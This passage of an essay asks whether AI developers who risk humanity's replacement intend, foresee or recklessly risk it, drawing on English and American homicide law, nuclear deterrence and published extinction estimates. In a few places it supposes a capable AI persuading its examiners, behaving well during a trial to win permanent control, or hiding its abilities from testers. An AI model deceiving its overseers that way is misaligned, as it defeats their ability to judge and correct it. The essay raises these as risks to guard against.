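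Scalia's argument doesn't help B much. He accepted that people can speak, a little loosely, of intending something that depends on a reasonably likely event they hope for, such as a Christmas trip to Louisiana that depends on the usual year-end bonus. B hopes that the AI will prove worthy. If B also thinks this reasonably likely, then B intends to hand over by both the majority's standard and Scalia's. B could appeal to the dissent only if B thought the AI unlikely to prove worthy.

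### Whether worthiness removes the evil

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose counts as purpose "unless the condition negatives [removes] the harm or evil sought to be prevented" by the law. Hawaii has enacted almost the same rule, and the official commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Conditional intent* (1972) gives two examples. A burglar who meant to steal only if the building was empty has no excuse, because the owner would still lose his property. But a man charged with attempted rape would have a defence if he meant to have sex with the woman only with her consent, because her consent would remove the evil that the law against rape exists to prevent. He would probably still be guilty of assault for what he had already done.

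Most conditions are like the burglar's. Alexander and Kessler (1997), in *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes*, list a purpose to kill unless allowed to escape and a purpose to steal unless there is no money in the house, and observe that the condition never makes the planned act lawful. Katyal (1996), in *Probable Failure of Conditional Purpose*, objects to the Code treating conditional and unconditional purpose as equivalent. One reason to object is that a person whose condition will almost certainly fail is much less dangerous than one who has no condition. Child answers that long odds do not reduce the fault once the condition has been met. If a man resolves to kill someone should he win the lottery twice, and then wins twice and kills, nobody would think him less at fault because the wins were unlikely.

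Whether B's condition resembles the empty building or the woman's consent depends on which evil replacement involves. If handing over would lead to everyone's death, the AI's worth affects what exists afterwards but not whether everyone dies. Similarly, a man might intend to throw his neighbour out of her house only if he can find a family who would enjoy it more. If he finds one, she still loses her house. The same goes for a handover in which people survive but lose control. Part of what is wrong with taking power over people is that they have not agreed to it, and that remains true even if the ruler is wise.

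B's condition helps more if the evil of replacement is that the future would be empty of value. Many people who fear replacement fear this as well as their own deaths, because they picture machines that feel nothing converting the planet into more machines. A worthy successor would, by definition, prevent that evil. So if humanity dwindled peacefully, B could answer at least one serious complaint, though not the complaints of people who wanted humanity itself to continue.

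The Code's rule concerns the evil that the law is meant to prevent, which may not be the one that troubles the defendant. A defender of B might say that the only evil worth preventing is replacement by something worse than humanity. But laws against homicide protect people whatever their killers think of those who would take their place. By that standard, the AI's worthiness removes B's reluctance to replace humanity but not most of the evil of doing so. Whether a sincere belief in the AI's worth could excuse B is a separate matter.

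This result could depend partly on who decides that the AI is worthy. In Faggella's formula, "you" would gladly prefer the AI, but it is unclear who "you" are. If the formula means that every living person, fully informed, would actually choose the AI, then the condition comes close to consent, and B is like the man who would go ahead only if the woman agreed. If it means that B thinks a wise person would choose the AI, then B is deciding for everyone else. A vote would fall between these two cases. Majorities can legitimately change who governs, so a vote might authorise some transfers of control, but no majority can consent to a minority's deaths. The AI itself would be the worst judge, because a system able to run the world might also be able to persuade its examiners that it should.

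It also matters whether people can reverse the judgement. Suppose B means to put the AI in charge for ten years, during which people can dismiss it at any time. That is still delegation, and B intends replacement only if B plans to make the arrangement permanent afterwards. The trial would give some evidence about the AI, but less than it appears to, because a system seeking permanent power would have good reason to behave well for ten years.

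The burglar in Hawaii's example can look through the windows before he breaks in, but B probably cannot find out whether an AI is worthy to rule without first building one that is able to. That AI would then be a means of replacement even if it failed the test. Suppose B has a 10% chance of building a system that could take over, and that one such system in four would pass B's test. The chance of a deliberate handover is then 2.5%, and the chance of a capable system that B finds unworthy and tries to contain is 7.5%. If containment works two times in three, there is another 2.5% chance of replacement, by an AI that B never meant to put in charge. The total risk is 5%. B aims at replacement in half of those cases and merely risks it in the other half, as D does in all of D's cases.

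These figures are invented, but they show why B's good faith about the condition is not enough. B's refusal to hand over protects people only if the AI cannot take control without B's consent. A more careful B would test smaller systems first, or would not build a system capable of taking over until someone had a reliable way to contain it. B could then still sincerely intend to hand over to a worthy AI, while exposing people to much less risk from an unworthy one.

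### Nuclear deterrence

During the Cold War, philosophers debated conditional intentions to do something catastrophic. A government that practises nuclear deterrence threatens to destroy an enemy's cities if the enemy attacks. If the threat is sincere, the government conditionally intends to kill millions of innocent people, while hoping it never has to.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka examined what he called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which says that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. He imagined a government that is likely to prevent a terrible attack only if it sincerely intends to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill innocent people to no purpose. Under the principle, it would therefore be wrong for the government to form the intention, even though doing so would probably save everyone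 on both sides.

Kavka concluded that forming the intention could be right although carrying it out would be wrong. An intention is usually bad because of the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention also has effects of its own, most importantly preventing the attack. Kavka therefore made an exception to the principle that it is wrong to intend a wrong act, for conditional intentions that a person adopts solely to prevent the condition from arising. He accepted the odd consequence that a rational and morally good person could not form such an intention, because he would know that he had conclusive reasons not to act on it when the time came. Such a person might have to make himself morally worse before he could deter the attack.

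Finnis, Boyle and Grisez argue in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) that someone who has decided to kill if a condition arises has already chosen to kill, even if they hope the occasion never comes. They also reject the suggestion that a nuclear power might only be bluffing, because deterrence is a public policy that many officials and soldiers carry out together, and it works only if they are ready to act on it. They conclude that Western governments should give up their deterrent, even at the risk of Soviet domination.

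If they are right about the deterrer, their argument applies at least as strongly to B, who has also made the choice and is waiting for the occasion. If Kavka is right, his exception still doesn't cover B. The deterrer forms his intention so that the condition will never arise, whereas B is working to make it arise and would be disappointed if it never did. B's intention also has no separate benefit like the enemy's restraint, and most of the good B hopes for comes from the handover itself.

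B has one reply that Kavka's deterrer lacks. Kavka's principle covers only acts that the agent knows to be wrong. The deterrer knows that retaliation would be wrong, while B believes that handing over to a worthy AI would be right. Under a stricter principle, which made it wrong to intend anything that is in fact wrong, this reply would fail unless B is correct about the handover. That depends largely on whether anyone may give humanity's place to a better successor without humanity's agreement. B could avoid that question by making everyone's free agreement part of the condition, but would then probably have to wait a very long time.

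## Foreseeing replacement as virtually certain

Builder C wants cures, not a successor of any kind. C doubts that the project will ever produce superintelligence, but is virtually certain that superintelligence would replace humanity. Under the doctrine of double effect, C belongs with D, because neither aims at replacement. English criminal law may group C with A instead. English judges have long held that a killer can intend a death he did not want if he was sure enough that his act would cause it. Lawyers call this oblique intention. The leading cases are all homicides, so "replacement" will for now mean everyone's death.

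### How sure a killer must be

The term comes from the philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he discussed Sir Walter Tyrrel, whose arrow killed King William II during a stag hunt. In one of Bentham's versions, Tyrrel aims at the stag and doesn't want to hurt the king, but shoots even though he sees that he is as likely to hit one as the other. Bentham said that Tyrrel kills the king intentionally, though only "obliquely". Bentham thought it was enough that the death looked likely, and English judges later argued for decades over whether that standard was too low.

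The argument came to a head with Pearl Hyam, who feared that her former lover was about to marry a Mrs Booth. One night she made sure that he was not at Mrs Booth's house and then set fire to it with petrol, killing two children. She said she had only wanted to frighten their mother. The trial judge told the jury that she had the necessary intent if she knew that death or serious injury was "highly probable", and they convicted her of murder. In *Hyam v DPP* (1974), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the conviction by three votes to two, but the majority disagreed about why. Lord Hailsham denied that foreseeing a result, even as highly probable, was the same as intending it. He voted to convict because she had deliberately exposed the people in the house to a serious risk. (The philosopher R. A. Duff later explained her guilt by her indifference to their lives.)

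The House of Lords raised the standard in *R v Moloney* (1985). A soldier and his stepfather, both very drunk, competed to see who could load a shotgun faster. The soldier won, pulled the trigger and killed his stepfather from about six feet away. He said he had not aimed and had never thought anyone might get hurt. The trial judge had told the jury that a man intends whatever he foresees will probably happen, whether he desires it or not. The court substituted manslaughter for murder, and Lord Bridge rejected the trial judge's definition. He concluded from earlier cases that the foreseen probability must be "little short of overwhelming", and added that foresight is only evidence from which a jury may infer intention. But he also said that a man who escapes his pursuers by boarding a plane he knows is going to Manchester intends to go there, even if it is the last place he wants to be.

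Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, finds two incompatible views in this speech. The first is that foresight is only evidence, so the jury must still look for an intention behind it. The second is that the traveller intends to go to Manchester simply because he knows the plane will take him there, which leaves nothing further to look for. The commentary *Woollin: more on foresight and all that* reconciles them by treating the traveller's case as an exception, so that foresight is evidence of intention unless the person foresees the result as morally certain, in which case it is intention.

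Lord Bridge suggested that juries ask whether the death was a "natural consequence" of the act, but he didn't include how probable the death had to be. A jury following this guidance soon convicted two striking miners of murder. The miners had pushed a concrete block off a bridge to stop a colleague from getting to work, and it killed his taxi driver. They said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the colleague. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, and the House of Lords agreed in *R v Hancock and Shankland* (1986) that the guidance was misleading.

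The Court of Appeal supplied a clearer standard the same year in *R v Nedrick*, after a man had poured paraffin through a front door and lit it, killing a child. The jury could infer intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the man had realised this. The House of Lords confirmed that standard in *R v Woollin* (1998), where Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious harm, but the judge told the jury they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it. The House of Lords replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter because that phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness.

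The direction judges give to juries is weaker than this apparent definition. Under it, jurors may not find intention without this foresight, but they may still acquit someone who had it. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), two men had thrown a youth from a bridge into a river. The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had gone too far by treating the rule as one of law rather than evidence, but upheld the murder convictions because the error had caused no injustice. So in English law, foresight of virtual certainty is still, strictly, evidence from which a jury may find intention.

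It is hard to see what C's foresight would be evidence of, since C plainly doesn't have the purpose a jury might infer from it. A jury that found intention would in effect be deciding that C was guilty enough for going ahead while sure of the result. The *Model Penal Code* avoids this difficulty by making knowledge a separate grade of culpability, so an American court can condemn someone for what he knew without saying that he intended it.

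### The bomb and the surgeon

Two of Lord Hailsham's examples in *Hyam* help show which foreseen deaths a person intends. In one, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo. He would gain nothing from the passengers' deaths and may regret them, but as Duff quotes Lord Hailsham, they are "a moral certainty if he carries out his intention". Lord Hailsham concluded that the man intends them. In the other, a surgeon knows that an operation will very probably kill her patient. Lord Hailsham thought it absurd to say that she intends to kill him.

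The words "if he carries out his intention" matter because the bomb might not work. Suppose the bomber is bad at making bombs and thinks this one has a one in five chance of exploding. He expects the passengers to live, so he could say he did not foresee their deaths as virtually certain. If the bomb did explode, it would be strange if his incompetence made him less of a murderer.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) sets out the successive drafts in which the Law Commission, the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, dealt with this. Under the 1989 draft, a person intends a result if he acts to bring it about or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This does not cover the incompetent bomber, who is aware only that the deaths might occur. The 1993 draft covers him because it is enough that he knows the deaths would occur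 "if he were to succeed in his purpose of causing some other result". His purpose is to blow up the aircraft, which would kill the passengers.

The 1993 wording therefore makes the chance of failure irrelevant, as it already is for direct intention. Ashton's example is an assassin who fires from so far away that he will almost certainly miss. If he hits, he has killed intentionally, because otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity.

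The same wording explains why the surgeon does not intend her patient's death, which is likely only because the operation is likely to fail. If she succeeds, he lives. But the wording does not exempt every rescuer. Ashton describes the legal scholar J. C. Smith's example of a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injuries but that the fire would kill the child. The injuries are certain even if the rescue succeeds. Smith therefore proposed adding that a person does not obliquely intend a result that it is his purpose to avoid.

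The Court of Appeal considered a harder case in *Re A (Conjoined Twins)* (2000). The weaker of two infant girls was alive only because of her sister's blood supply. Without an operation both would die, but separating them was certain to kill the weaker girl. Two of the three judges held that the surgeons would intend her death in the *Woollin* sense. The court authorised the operation anyway, so a finding of oblique intention does not always make an act unlawful.

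Parliament has never enacted the Commission's wording. Before its 2006 report on homicide, the Law Commission's *Murder Manslaughter and Infanticide consultation* compared a definition based on the earlier draft with codifying the judges' rule, and asked whether equating foresight of a virtually certain result with intention was just. The 1993 wording is still the best guide to cases like C's, because it leads to sensible results for both the incompetent bomber and the surgeon.

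### Builder C and the chance of failure

Suppose C thinks the project has a 20% chance of producing superintelligence, and is 99% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. C then thinks the project has about a 20% chance of killing everyone. C must also expect the superintelligence to deliver the cures some years before it kills everyone, because otherwise nobody would be left to cure.

Whether C intends those deaths depends on the wording of the legal test. Under the *Woollin* direction, the deaths must be a virtual certainty as a result of the defendant's actions, and the *Model Penal Code* similarly requires that defendants be aware their conduct is practically certain to cause the result. Read literally, neither test covers C, who takes only a 20% risk. Under the Law Commission's 1993 draft, C intends everyone's death, because C knows it would follow if the project succeeded.

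A rival might be sure of being able to build superintelligence and think it has an 80% chance of being safe. The rival would then see the same 20% chance of everyone's death as C does. Under the 1993 draft, the rival is taking a risk and C intends to kill, although the danger to everyone else is the same.

There is a reasonable case for this difference. C's likely failure is not a precaution, because C works every day to make it less likely. Each success brings everyone closer to death, whereas the rival can succeed completely without anyone dying. But the people at risk have no reason to care why the figure is 20%, and it seems odd that C would be less at fault if C were more optimistic about safety and also more confident of success. The difference reflects something about what C has decided to accept, but it is too small to outweigh a big difference in risk. If the rival's risk were 60%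 and C's 20%, C's intention would be a poor reason to think the rival less culpable.

C might reply that the purpose is only to find cures, and that a simpler system could find them before anyone builds superintelligence. But people also intend the means they choose. Ashton cites a 1960 case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt an official. If C plans to get the cures from superintelligence, building it is part of succeeding. C would have a better answer if C actually planned to use simpler systems and stop there.

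Many developers would prefer to compare themselves with the surgeon. They say that someone will build superintelligence and they want to build it first because others would be less careful. Suppose one of them believes this and also believes that the attempt has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Success for this developer means humanity survives, so under the 1993 wording the developer does not intend the deaths, even though they are far more likely than in C's case. That doesn't make the attempt acceptable. The surgeon's patient was presumably very ill already and had agreed to the operation, whereas the developer has not asked for humanity's consent and would have to show that humanity was in comparable danger without the project. The comparison also fails if the developer's real purpose is profit, since a company could profit and humanity could still die.

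### Stated probabilities

Some leaders of AI companies and prominent AI researchers have given high estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. In February 2025, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was a 20% chance of "annihilation". At an Axios event that September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) put the current risk of extinction "well into the realm of double-digit percentages".

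Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (10 September 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, had told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". It also quoted Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and warned that "most people could die". He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the danger. In November, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*,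 2026).

These statements are about different events. Hinton was talking about extinction and Christiano about losing control, which people might survive. "Really, really badly" could include a disaster that leaves most people alive and in charge. Christiano gave a time frame but no probability in his November warning, and listeners could take "high risk" to mean anything from 20% to well over half.

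The figures also cover what everyone does, whereas criminal law is concerned with what the defendant's own act will cause. A chief executive might put the chance of global catastrophe at 25% and think that his own company adds one percentage point to that risk, or even reduces it. A single overall figure also doesn't separate the chance that a project succeeds from the chance that its success would lead to humanity's replacement. C and the rival would both tell a journalist "20%", but only C is virtually certain that success would lead to replacement. It would be more useful to ask, "If your project achieves what you want, how likely is it that humanity loses its place?"

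The speaker may also not quite believe the number. Giving a figure in an interview commits him to nothing, and it can make a company's product sound powerful or its leader sound candid. The trial judge in *Moloney* told jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look into his mind, and had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances. For a developer, this evidence would include private memos, spending on safety, and whether the company ever gave up money because of the risk. If a leader says 25% and behaves as though the risk were zero, either he does not believe the figure or he believes it and gives it no weight. Even so, by giving a serious figure he admits that he has noticed the danger, and he could hardly claim later that it had never occurred to him.

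English law has no numerical threshold. In *Moloney*, Lord Bridge thought it impossible to define degrees of probability precisely for every situation in human affairs. The placements below are therefore estimates. Each percentage is the chance that everyone dies if the project succeeds, a condition taken from the Law Commission's 1993 draft.

| Foreseen chance of death if the project succeeds | "Highly probable" (trial judge in *Hyam*) | "Virtually certain" (*Woollin*) |
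|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | No |
| 25% | No | No |
| 50% | Probably not | No |
| 95% | Yes | Doubtful |
| 99% | Yes | Probably |

So none of the numbers that Musk, Amodei and Hinton gave is close to virtual certainty, unless one of them holds a belief like C's that his number doesn't reflect. Teslo quotes an unnamed laboratory builder who expected AI to rule permanently. He may have been closer to virtual certainty, at least about loss of control, though he gave no number.

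The 95% row is doubtful because of the words "barring some unforeseen intervention". Suppose a developer has an untested method for controlling the system and gives it a one in twenty chance of working. He has foreseen a way out, however unlikely, so death is not a virtual certainty to him. Another developer may have no idea what could save people and say 95% only because he thinks nobody should be completely sure of anything. He is closer to virtual certainty, although he gives the same number.

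Not much should depend on whether a developer foresees replacement as virtually certain or only very likely. With eight billion people alive, a 95% chance of killing everyone means 7.6 billion expected deaths and a 99% chance means 7.92 billion. Ireland's Law Reform Commission points out that a virtual-certainty rule leaves many socially unacceptable risks outside the definition of murder. Lord Steyn conceded something similar in *Woollin*, using the example of a terrorist who plants a time bomb, gives enough warning for the public to leave, and kills the expert who tries to defuse it. The terrorist probably did not foresee that death as virtually certain, so he may escape a murder conviction. Lord Steyn could accept this because the terrorist would still be guilty of manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence. A developer who warns the world about a dangerous system and leaves others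 to contain it is in much the same position as the terrorist.

The line could become more important in England and Wales, where murder currently includes killing with intent to cause serious injury. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) proposes to reserve a new crime of first-degree murder, which would carry a mandatory life sentence, for people who intended to kill. When it announced the proposals in June, the Law Commission explained that someone who knew of a risk of death or serious injury and unreasonably took it would be guilty of reckless manslaughter. The final report is due in 2028, according to the project page, *Law of homicide* (2026).

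### Adding up small risks

A developer could also approach certainty by taking a small risk many times. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and he put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against using such a figure to approve releases one at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. He notes that after a few dozen such releases, humanity would be more likely to be extinct than alive.

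If each release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity has a 0.98 chance of surviving one release and a 0.98 × 0.98 chance of surviving two. The chance that at least one of 35 releases ends in extinction is 1 − 0.98^35, or about 51%. This risk passes 95% at 149 releases and 99% at 228. With one release a month, it would reach 51% in just under three years.

The risks may not be independent, however. Suppose the 2% reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a training method that every laboratory uses produces systems that turn on people, and the first release would settle it. If people survive that release, the method is safe and later releases add no risk, so the total stays at 2%. But new releases are usually more capable than old ones, and a method that controls a weak system may fail on a strong one. Surviving the early releases would then be little evidence that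 later ones are safe, and the later risks could be well above 2%.

Even if the total approaches 100%, Simons denies that this amounts to knowingly causing harm. Someone who drives 700,000 miles over a lifetime can predict at least one accident that damages someone else's property, even without being at fault. Walmart employs so many people that it can be statistically certain that thousands are undocumented, however carefully it screens them. Simons thinks it would be wrong to convict the driver of knowingly destroying property or the company of knowingly hiring undocumented workers. In a footnote, he allows that statistical knowledge may count for more in limited circumstances, such as when someone knowingly imposes a high, concentrated risk of serious harm on another person.

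Simons's argument still has some force when a single failure would kill everyone. A developer deciding whether to make the twentieth release foresees a 2% chance that it will be fatal, which is far from certainty however many people would die. Also, no single company makes all 35 releases. If five companies made seven each, each company's releases would carry a total risk of about 13%.

But the driver and Walmart differ from the developer in who bears the risk. The driver spreads a tiny risk over many strangers, and hardly changes any one person's chance of suffering a loss. AI developers expose the same eight billion people with each release, so after 35 releases each of those people has faced a 51% chance of death. That is a high and concentrated risk of the kind Simons had in mind, at least when the releases are taken together. The driver's case also depends on each journey being reasonable,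 and even a single release with a 2% chance of killing everyone may be unjustified.

Repeated risk is closest to knowledge when a person decides on the whole series in advance. Suppose a man has a revolver with fifty chambers and one bullet. If he spins the cylinder and fires once at a sleeping neighbour, he takes a 2% risk with her life. If he resolves to do this every morning for a year, the chance that he will kill her is over 99.9%. The fact that each shot was probably harmless would hardly let him say he didn't know she would die. The same is true of a developer who adopts a policy of releasing every new system whose risk falls under a 2% limit, for as long as there are systems to release. The developer may not know which release will be fatal, but knows that one almost certainly will be.

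The possibility of total failure also removes a defence that Walmart has. When Walmart finds that its screening has missed someone, it can improve the screening, so a policy that produces some errors can still be responsible. A developer cannot learn from an error that kills everyone. A more careful developer would therefore set a limit in advance on the total risk from all its releases. If that limit were 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of at most about 0.058%, or roughly one in 1,700.

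## Taking a known risk: recklessness

Builder D wants cures and dreads replacement, which here still means everyone's death, and puts the chance of replacement at 10%. D neither aims at replacement nor foresees it as virtually certain, so if D is criminally liable at all, it will be for recklessness.

### What D believes and what a jury decides

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person acts recklessly if they knowingly take a substantial and unjustified risk, and taking it is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.

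English law requires less, because the risk doesn't have to be substantial and the departure from proper conduct doesn't have to be gross. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 had set light to newspapers behind a shop and left them burning under a plastic bin. They expected the fire to go out on the concrete, but it spread to the shop and did about £1 million of damage. The jury convicted them under an earlier case, *R v Caldwell*, which allowed juries to call people reckless for overlooking a risk that would have been obvious to an ordinary adult. The House of Lords quashed the convictions and abandoned *Caldwell*. A person is now reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will happen and "it is, in the circumstances known to him, unreasonable to take the risk".

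Awareness of the risk is the only part of recklessness that depends wholly on D's own mind, and D plainly has it. Häggström thinks the heads of the leading AI companies have it too. In 2023 interviews, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

The jury, not D, decides whether the risk was justified and how far D departed from proper conduct. D may sincerely think that cures are worth a 10% chance of everyone's death and still be reckless. But the jury applies its standard to the facts as D knew them. If an engineer had secretly switched off a safety test, the jury would have to assess D's decision as though the test had been running.

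Lawyers disagree about whose estimate of the risk counts. Suppose the evidence supports only a one in 10,000 chance of replacement. Some theorists would still judge D by D's own estimate of 10%, because that is the risk D chose to run. Others would ask what risk a reasonable person would have inferred from the evidence. Robinson gives an example that favours the second view. A law professor takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv, although television reports have convinced him that it is a war zone. All the violence is in Ramallah, and the children are never in danger. Robinson assumes that most people would not want to convict the professor.

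On the second view, D could avoid conviction by showing that the 10% figure was baseless. That argument would be awkward for the head of an AI laboratory, particularly because other prominent researchers have given similar figures.

### Larger harms, smaller risks

Under the Code, juries must consider the "nature and degree" of a risk, so a probability too small to matter in one case can be substantial in another. A one in a thousand chance of denting a parked car is not worth worrying about, but no airline could keep flying if one flight in a thousand crashed.

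Expected deaths are a rough measure of a risk. If a project will save 80,000 lives but has a probability *p* of killing *H* people, the expected number of deaths is *p* × *H*. On average, the project saves more people than it kills only if *p* is below 80,000 ÷ *H*.

| People who would die if it went wrong | Highest probability at which the project still saves lives on average |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 8% |
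| 100 million | 0.08% |
| 8 billion | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

About 60 million people die each year, so to outweigh the 800 million expected deaths from D's project, D's cures would have to prevent the equivalent of every death in the world for more than 13 years. D might claim that they would, since a superintelligence could perhaps end disease and ageing. Each person would then have a 90% chance of a much longer life and a 10% chance of an early death. D hasn't asked people whether they would accept that bet. Someone with terminal cancer might gladly accept it, but a healthy twenty-year-old might not.

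Averages also leave out how people feel about very bad outcomes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares bets on a fair coin toss. In one, a person wins 10 or loses 1, and in another, they win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but most people are at least somewhat averse to risk and would much prefer the first. For them, the tolerable probability of a catastrophe falls faster than in the table.

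Clatterbuck and colleagues mainly ask what attitude to risk an AI assistant should have. On one of their models, an assistant should copy the attitude of the person it acts for. They imagine Nate, who would take a 50% chance of a table at a fashionable restaurant, and Kate, who would rather be sure of a mediocre dinner. An assistant that gambled with Kate's dinner because Nate likes gambling would serve her badly. D is in a similar position towards the rest of humanity, and D's willingness to take risks is a poor guide to what other people would accept.

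### The taxi driver and the Faust parameter

Häggström begins his paper with a taxi driver who is taking a passenger and two family members across a canal. The bridge has started to lift, and the driver offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Häggström then compares the driver to Altman, who at the time was deciding whether to release GPT-5. He notes that the probability is unknown in Altman's case, that far more could be gained or lost, and that the driver at least asks his passengers. He concludes that Altman has an even stronger duty than the driver to hold back.

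The second difference helps Altman somewhat, because a useful AI system is worth far more than five minutes. But Häggström calculates that even a one in a million chance of killing everyone would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous harms. He also does not insist on zero risk, since even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914.

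Scott Aaronson's Faust parameter, the risk of extinction he would accept from AI, was 2%. That corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, 20,000 times as many as in Häggström's example. Aaronson defends the figure by arguing that humanity faces many other dangers and that AI might save it from them.

This argument works for some numbers. If other dangers have a 6% chance of ending humanity this century, and AI would halve that, then accepting a 2% risk from AI lowers the total to about 4.9% (2% plus 98% of 3%). D's 10% risk would instead raise the total to 12.7%. Even if D's system removed every other danger, the total would still be 10%, so D could defend the risk on grounds of survival alone only if the other dangers together exceeded 10%.

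The option to delay also weakens the argument. A 6% risk spread over a century comes to about 0.6 percentage points per decade. If ten more years of safety research would cut D's risk from 10% to 9%, humanity would be safer if D waited. Aaronson's reason therefore supports building AI eventually, but supports building it now only if waiting would do little to make it safer.

Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, and he doubts that their present tests can show it. No finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet. A capable system might also hide its abilities from the testers, and a laboratory has to run a system internally before testing it. These objections matter legally because careful testing is one of the most natural grounds on which D could deny a gross departure from proper conduct. D could add that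 every other laboratory runs the same tests. That would be some evidence of reasonable care, but a whole industry can fall short of the Code's standard, which is the conduct of a law-abiding person.

Asking people first would strengthen D's case more than testing would. Häggström accepts that nobody could run a large engineering project if every person affected had a veto. He instead wants democratic consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but no AI company has such consent.

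### The atmosphere in 1945

Others considered risking everyone's life before AI developers did. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, some people worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that most of the physicists thought this would probably not happen, but three of them studied it more closely. In a report dated 1946, they found ignition very unlikely but called "further work on the subject highly desirable". The project had already exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945. Häggström compares their report to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which concluded that the system was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, but that more research was needed.

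Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know this when they went ahead, so they may still have been reckless. They had a better case than D, though, because they thought the probability of ignition was extremely low and could use established physics to estimate it. D believes the risk is 10% and has no comparable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave.

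They had less to say about why the test was urgent. The United States had started the project largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

### "A rival would build it anyway"

D does have a rival, which is D's best justification for going ahead. D argues that the project carries a 10% risk, but that if D stops, there is a 90% chance that a less careful competitor will build a similar system with a 12% risk. The risk if D stops is therefore 0.9 × 12%, or 10.8%. By this argument, going ahead lowers the risk to humanity by 0.8 percentage points, which saves 64 million lives on average.

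If those numbers are right, and D's project replaces the rival's, this is a serious argument. Whether a risk is justified depends partly on the alternatives, and people have little reason to complain about a project that makes them safer.

But D chose all the numbers, and small changes make stopping the safer choice. If the rival has an 80% chance of building, the risk from stopping is 9.6%. If the rival's system has an 11% risk, the risk from stopping is 9.9%. Stopping is also safer if D's own project is one percentage point more dangerous than D thinks. Nobody can estimate any of these quantities that precisely, and D stands to gain or lose money and reputation depending on the answer.

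The rival laboratory may also have reasoned the same way about the first. Each would then build because it thought the other was more dangerous, and at least one of them would be wrong. Something like this has happened before. Häggström describes how OpenAI's founders combined idealism with distrust of DeepMind, and how distrust of OpenAI later gave rise to Anthropic and then xAI. Each group could say it was making AI safer, but each also added a competitor.

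D's calculation also assumes that the rival gives up once D builds. If the rival continues anyway, and the two risks are independent, humanity survives only if both projects turn out safe. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.892, so the total risk is about 19.7%, nearly twice what it would be if D stopped. D therefore needs to explain how building first would prevent the rival from building at all.

Racing can also raise the risk by making a rival less careful. If the rival's risk is 12% because it is hurrying to stay ahead of D, and would be 8% if D stopped, then stopping would lower the total risk to 7.2%. D can't assume that a rival would be as careless without a race as it is during one.

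Section 3.02 of the Code has a similar rule. It gives a defence to people who choose the lesser of two evils, but a person loses that defence for crimes that require only recklessness if he was reckless in creating the situation that forced the choice or in judging that his act was necessary. D may have been reckless in both ways, by joining the race and by trusting convenient numbers.

One can also accept the numbers and reply that responsibility is shared. A getaway driver is no less guilty because the robbers could easily have hired someone else. If every laboratory could excuse itself by pointing to the others, they could together cause a catastrophe for which nobody was to blame. Häggström similarly says that an explanation of why companies race is "not automatically an excuse for it". He compares the companies to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does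 better by defecting but everyone would do better if all cooperated. He also quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", which leaves out the people who decide to build it.

This reply shows that D is answerable for D's own part, but not that D ought to stop if stopping really would make everyone less safe. The rival argument can still reduce D's culpability if D acts like someone who believes it. Such a developer would publicly promise to stop if the main competitors stopped, press governments for an agreement binding them all, and use any lead to slow down. D deserves less credit if D cites rivals to investors but never mentions them to regulators.

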